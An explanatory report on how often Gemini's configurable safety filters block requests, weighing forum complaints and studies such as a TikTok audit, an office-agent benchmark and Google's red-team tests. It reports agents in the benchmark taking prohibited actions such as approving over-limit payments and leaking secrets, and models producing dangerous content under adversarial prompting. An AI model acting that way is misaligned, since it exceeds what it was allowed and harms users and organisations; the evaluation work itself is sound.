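Google's moderation guide recommends turning off the filters so that they don't interfere with Gemini's assessment of the material. A team building a content moderation system on Vertex AI chose BLOCK_NONE for all four categories, then read that the setting was not available to everyone. The team could not find a way to request access in the Google Cloud console, so it asked on Google's cloud forum how to do so and whether OFF needed approval.

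Google's documentation places no such restriction on OFF. That setting would probably have been enough, because the team needed Gemini's assessment of the content more than the filter's ratings. The filters for child abuse material and personal data would stay on, but the team had already planned for their blocks.

The route to BLOCK_NONE used to be clearer, though not easier. In 2024, Brotis wanted help editing a novel and learned from a reply in *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help* that Vertex AI customers could apply through a form or switch to monthly invoiced billing. Brotis found that invoiced billing was for businesses expecting to spend about 40,000 a year. Access would not have solved the problem anyway, because the API gave the reason for the block as OTHER, which is not one of the adjustable categories. Brotis could only guess that a fight scene had caused it.

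### How far to trust forum reports

People whose requests go through have little reason to post, so a forum attracts the developers with the worst experiences. The number of replies is also a poor guide to the number of incidents, because many posts in the AI Studio thread are daily reminders addressed to Kilpatrick.

The reports often omit the blocked text as well. In *Bug/Feedback*, a paying customer who writes adult fiction and psychological thrillers complained that AI Studio ignored "Block None" but did not include any of the prompts. The filter may have blocked them by mistake, or they may have contained something that Google prohibits everywhere. In the 2026 cases, users often could not have shown the full response because AI Studio had deleted it.

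No one can work out an error rate from these posts. One user estimated that at least 70% of the blocks they saw were false positives. Even if that is right, it covers only one person's blocks and doesn't measure what share of all requests a filter wrongly blocks.

The complaints are also almost all about the filters blocking too much. Well-documented reports of filters being too lax are hard to find. The closest is an AI Studio user's remark that people with bad intentions could easily get around the filter, but the user gave no test results. This doesn't mean under-blocking is rare. A wrongly blocked request returns an error straight away, but harmful text that gets past the filter arrives as a normal, successful answer, and the developer may never see it.

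## What researchers have measured

Researchers have counted how often Gemini blocks a request, but apparently none has measured how often its configurable filters are wrong. In most of the studies, researchers were using Gemini for another task, such as judging the mood of a sentence, and noted how many requests got no answer.

### Harmless sentences and ordinary photographs

In *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) asked Gemini Pro, an early model, to rate from 1 to 10 how happy the writer of a short text was. They wrote 20 texts, many of them about restaurants and holidays, translated each into ten languages and ran every version several times. They kept the filters at their default, which at the time blocked content rated medium and above.

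The filters almost always blocked a line about a restaurant where the food was good but the waiter shot someone. It is harder to see why they blocked a sarcastic remark about eating where the local bullies hang out. They blocked that remark in all ten Japanese runs, none of the Chinese runs, and some runs in every other language. None of the 20 texts is a request for anything harmful, so every block seems to be over-blocking. However, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous texts, so the filters would probably block everyday messages less often.

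Buscemi and Proverbio were concerned that even Gemini's assessment of safety seemed partly random. Some of this may be because the model words its answer differently on each run, as in Google's stubbed-toe example. But ten blocks out of ten in Japanese and none in Chinese is too consistent to be chance, so language probably mattered. French had the fewest blocks and Spanish the most, which contradicts some forum users' suspicion that English does better than every other language.

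These results are now out of date, since Google has changed both the models and the default. The same is true of *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps*, in which Rädsch, Mayer and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, on 37,171 questions about 1,704 ordinary photographs. A typical question was how many cows were in the picture, or which cup was closer to the camera. The team could adjust the text filters but not the image filters, which required a higher-tier account. As a result, 2% of the tasks went unanswered.

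Two percent would be about 740 questions, but these might not all be separate mistakes. Each photograph came with about 22 questions, so if the filter was responding to the photographs themselves, rejecting only 34 of them could produce the same figure.

The appendix that reports the problem doesn't specify which Gemini model's answers were missing or how the team scored them. If missing answers counted as wrong, the filters may have lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's rank by one place, since it finished only 0.2 percentage points behind Llama 3.2 90B.

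### The TikTok audit

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, August 2026) describes using Gemini as a content moderator. The researchers set up TikTok accounts that posed as users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, and collected 36,971 videos by scrolling or by searching for words linked to harmful content. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each video in a sample was harmful, once from the video file and once from eight still frames with the caption and a transcript.

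Google's servers blocked 57 of about 5,300 video files and 64 of about 5,300 sets of frames, or roughly 1.1% overall. The researchers could link a block to a type of harm only when the video came from a search, as it did for 23 of the 64 blocked sets of frames. The block rate was about 4.8% for videos from searches for nudity, 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, 0.7% for shocking content, 0.5% for disordered eating, and close to zero for dangerous challenges, gambling and drugs.

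A blocked video gets no verdict, so it drops out of the count. If blocked videos are harmful more often than the rest, the audit understates how much of TikTok's content is harmful. To test how large this effect could be, Saffari and Pierri counted all 96 sets of frames without a usable verdict, including some with unreadable replies, first as harmful and then as harmless. Italy's share of harmful videos, reported as 35.5%, then ranged from 35.0% to 36.5%. Across the main results, the shift was at most 1 to 3 percentage points, and Italy still ranked first. The distortion is probably larger for nudity on its own, where about one video in 21 was missing.

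Gemini's ratings were a bigger source of error than the blocked videos. On a test sample labeled by native speakers, it missed 48 of the 100 harmful videos it rated from frames and flagged 24 harmless ones.

The blocks are also weak evidence about the configurable filters. They carried the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT, which points to the core protections. The authors suggest that setting BLOCK_NONE could relax the blocks, but no setting affects the core protections. The 1.1% is therefore more likely to measure those protections than the configurable filters.

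The block rate also did not consistently rise with the amount of harmful content. Italian accounts had the highest estimated share of harmful videos but the lowest block rate, at about 0.7% compared with 1.5% in France. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest group of harmful videos for the Italian accounts. There were only 22 Italian blocks across both formats, so chance may explain part of the gap.

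### Ten blocks in 13,500 runs

Blocks were much rarer in a test of office work. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave AI agents tasks such as approving a payment or sharing a customer record. It paired each suspicious task with a legitimate one that had the same goal but proper permission. Twelve models attempted every task three times in early November 2026.

Vendors' safety filters ended ten of the 13,500 runs: three of Gemini 4, one of Gemini 3.8 Flash, four of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two of Claude Opus 5.5. They ended no runs of the other eight models, which came from OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance. All ten blocks occurred on suspicious tasks, eight of them on a single task about leaking secrets, so they provide very little evidence for comparing vendors.

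The results on legitimate tasks are more informative. The filters blocked none of the two Gemini models' 1,128 attempts. That is encouraging for a company with similar work, although the benchmark repeats the same 188 tasks and Zhao and Lin don't give safety settings with their counts.

On suspicious tasks, filters stopped one run of Gemini 3.8 Flash, while 59 others ended in a prohibited action. These 59 should not all be counted as under-blocking, because an agent that approves a payment above someone's limit may write nothing that a filter for harassment, hate speech, or sexual or dangerous content should catch. Developers of such agents need permission checks in their own systems, whatever filter thresholds they choose.

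### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Some researchers count a block as a success. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean project on the risks of generative AI, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with 1,160 image prompts. About 40% were blocked, even though the team tried prompts up to three times. The team took this as a sign that the model had recognized unsafe requests. For one type of prompt, so few results remained that the team could score only three, which it also interpreted as strong enforcement. It may have been, but a filter that blocked at random would also have left few results.

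Suppose a developer sends 1,000 prompts, 950 harmless and 50 harmful, through each of two hypothetical filters, and each filter blocks 20.

| Invented figures | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked, out of 50 | 18 | 2 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, out of 950 | 2 | 18 |
| Block rate | 2% | 2% |
| Over-blocking: share of harmless prompts blocked | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Under-blocking: share of harmful prompts let through | 64% | 96% |

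Both filters block 2% of prompts, but B blocks more harmless prompts and misses more harmful ones. Nine out of ten prompts that B blocks are harmless, yet it lets 98% of harmless prompts through. So a filter can seem absurd to the people it blocks even though most users never notice it.

Calculating the two error rates requires labeling every prompt, including the ones that pass. The four main studies of Gemini mostly used their blocks for other purposes.

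| Study | Gemini model | Safety settings | Sample | Blocked | How the authors treated a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buscemi and Proverbio, 2024 | Gemini Pro | Default | 20 texts in 10 languages, repeated | No overall rate given | Left it out of the mood ratings |
| Rädsch and colleagues, February 2025 | 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash | Text filters adjusted, image filters locked | 37,171 questions | 2% | As an unanswered task on a harmless image |
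| Saffari and Pierri, August 2026 | 2.5 Flash | Not stated | About 5,300 inputs in each of two formats | 1.1% | As a missing verdict |
| Zhao and Lin, November 2026 | 4 and 3.8 Flash | Not stated | 1,125 runs per model | 0.3% and 0.1% | As safe on a suspicious task, as a failure on a legitimate one |

Content labels don't always show whether a filter made the right decision, because that also depends on what the application is for. In the TikTok audit, native speakers judged 102 of 300 test videos harmful, and Google's servers blocked between two and six of the 300, depending on the format. At least 96 harmful videos got past the filters. That would be a serious failure in an app that picks videos for children, but in the audit the harmful videos were supposed to get through, so the few blocks were the errors.

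### Harmful content that gets through

A proper test of under-blocking would resemble *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tests a different company's filter. That paper uses 720 harmful and 250 safe prompts and separately counts answers, model refusals, blocked prompts and blocked responses. It also compares two ways of using the filter's score. One blocks every prompt that scores 0.5 or more. The other blocks prompts that score 0.9 or more, allows those below 0.3, and checks the model's answer before releasing it if the score is in between.

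Two searches of research preprints found no such test of Gemini's configurable filters, at one threshold or several, though one may exist elsewhere. It would not be hard to run, since a developer can send the same labeled prompts at each threshold and count the codes returned.

The closest evidence comes from a study of scams. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) gave models 1,377 coding prompts and checked whether the resulting code pointed to malicious websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filtering blocked 553 of the prompts, including about half of the 342 that openly referred to something risky. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of those 342 prompts were blocked and 144 produced malicious code, compared with 35 for Pro.

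Pro's filter may not explain the whole difference. When Pro wrote code in response to the openly risky prompts, the code was malicious about 21% of the time, compared with 43% for Flash. Either Pro itself was less likely to write malicious code, or the filter had blocked the prompts most likely to produce it. Some of the blocks may have been mistakes, because 380 were of prompts that didn't explicitly mention a scam. If the researchers kept Google's defaults, the configurable filters were off for both models, so the blocks came from some other protection.

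Tests of the whole system can hide this kind of detail, but *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, at least separates blocks by the system from refusals by the model. It found that GPT-5 avoided harmful output more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and that most of the harmless results came from refusals. A developer deciding whether to turn on a filter needs separate counts, because the safety settings control only the system's blocks.

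### Is the model safe enough without filters?

Google cites the model's "inherent safety" as its reason for leaving the filters off. Google's tests partly support this, but they also show that safety depends heavily on who is using the app.

To test Gemini 2.5, Google had other Gemini models try to draw out answers that broke its rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content in 24.3% of these tests and 2.5 Flash in 26.9%, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 38.3% for 1.5 Flash. The 1.5 models were the "-002" versions, the first with the filters off by default.

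The filters were probably off in these tests, since Google treated safety filtering as an extra protection that product teams could add after seeing the test results. The rates are also much higher than ordinary users would see, because the attackers kept adjusting their prompts to get a bad answer. Gemini models judged the answers, which may have introduced errors.

Google's standard safety tests gave more mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's policy violation rate was 8.2 percentage points lower than 1.5 Flash's for English text, but 1.1 points higher for other languages and 6.4 points higher for prompts with images. Google's staff read the flagged answers and found that the increases were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor cases. The real violations were mostly responses to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often in fiction. The configurable filters cover both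 categories, so a developer who doesn't want such material has a good reason to turn those two filters on.

Outsiders have had trouble checking Google's claims. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the safety information in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager", and that Google had promised a fuller report. The fuller report included the attack results. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives a text safety result within 0.10 percentage points of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. This suggests the two models are about equally safe, but it doesn't show how often either produces harmful text, with or without filters.

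Based on these figures, the model alone looks adequate for cooperative users but not for an app that attracts people trying to misuse it. It is still unknown whether the configurable filters would help much for such an app. Google could test this by repeating its attacks at each filter threshold, then publish how many harmful and harmless answers the filters block.
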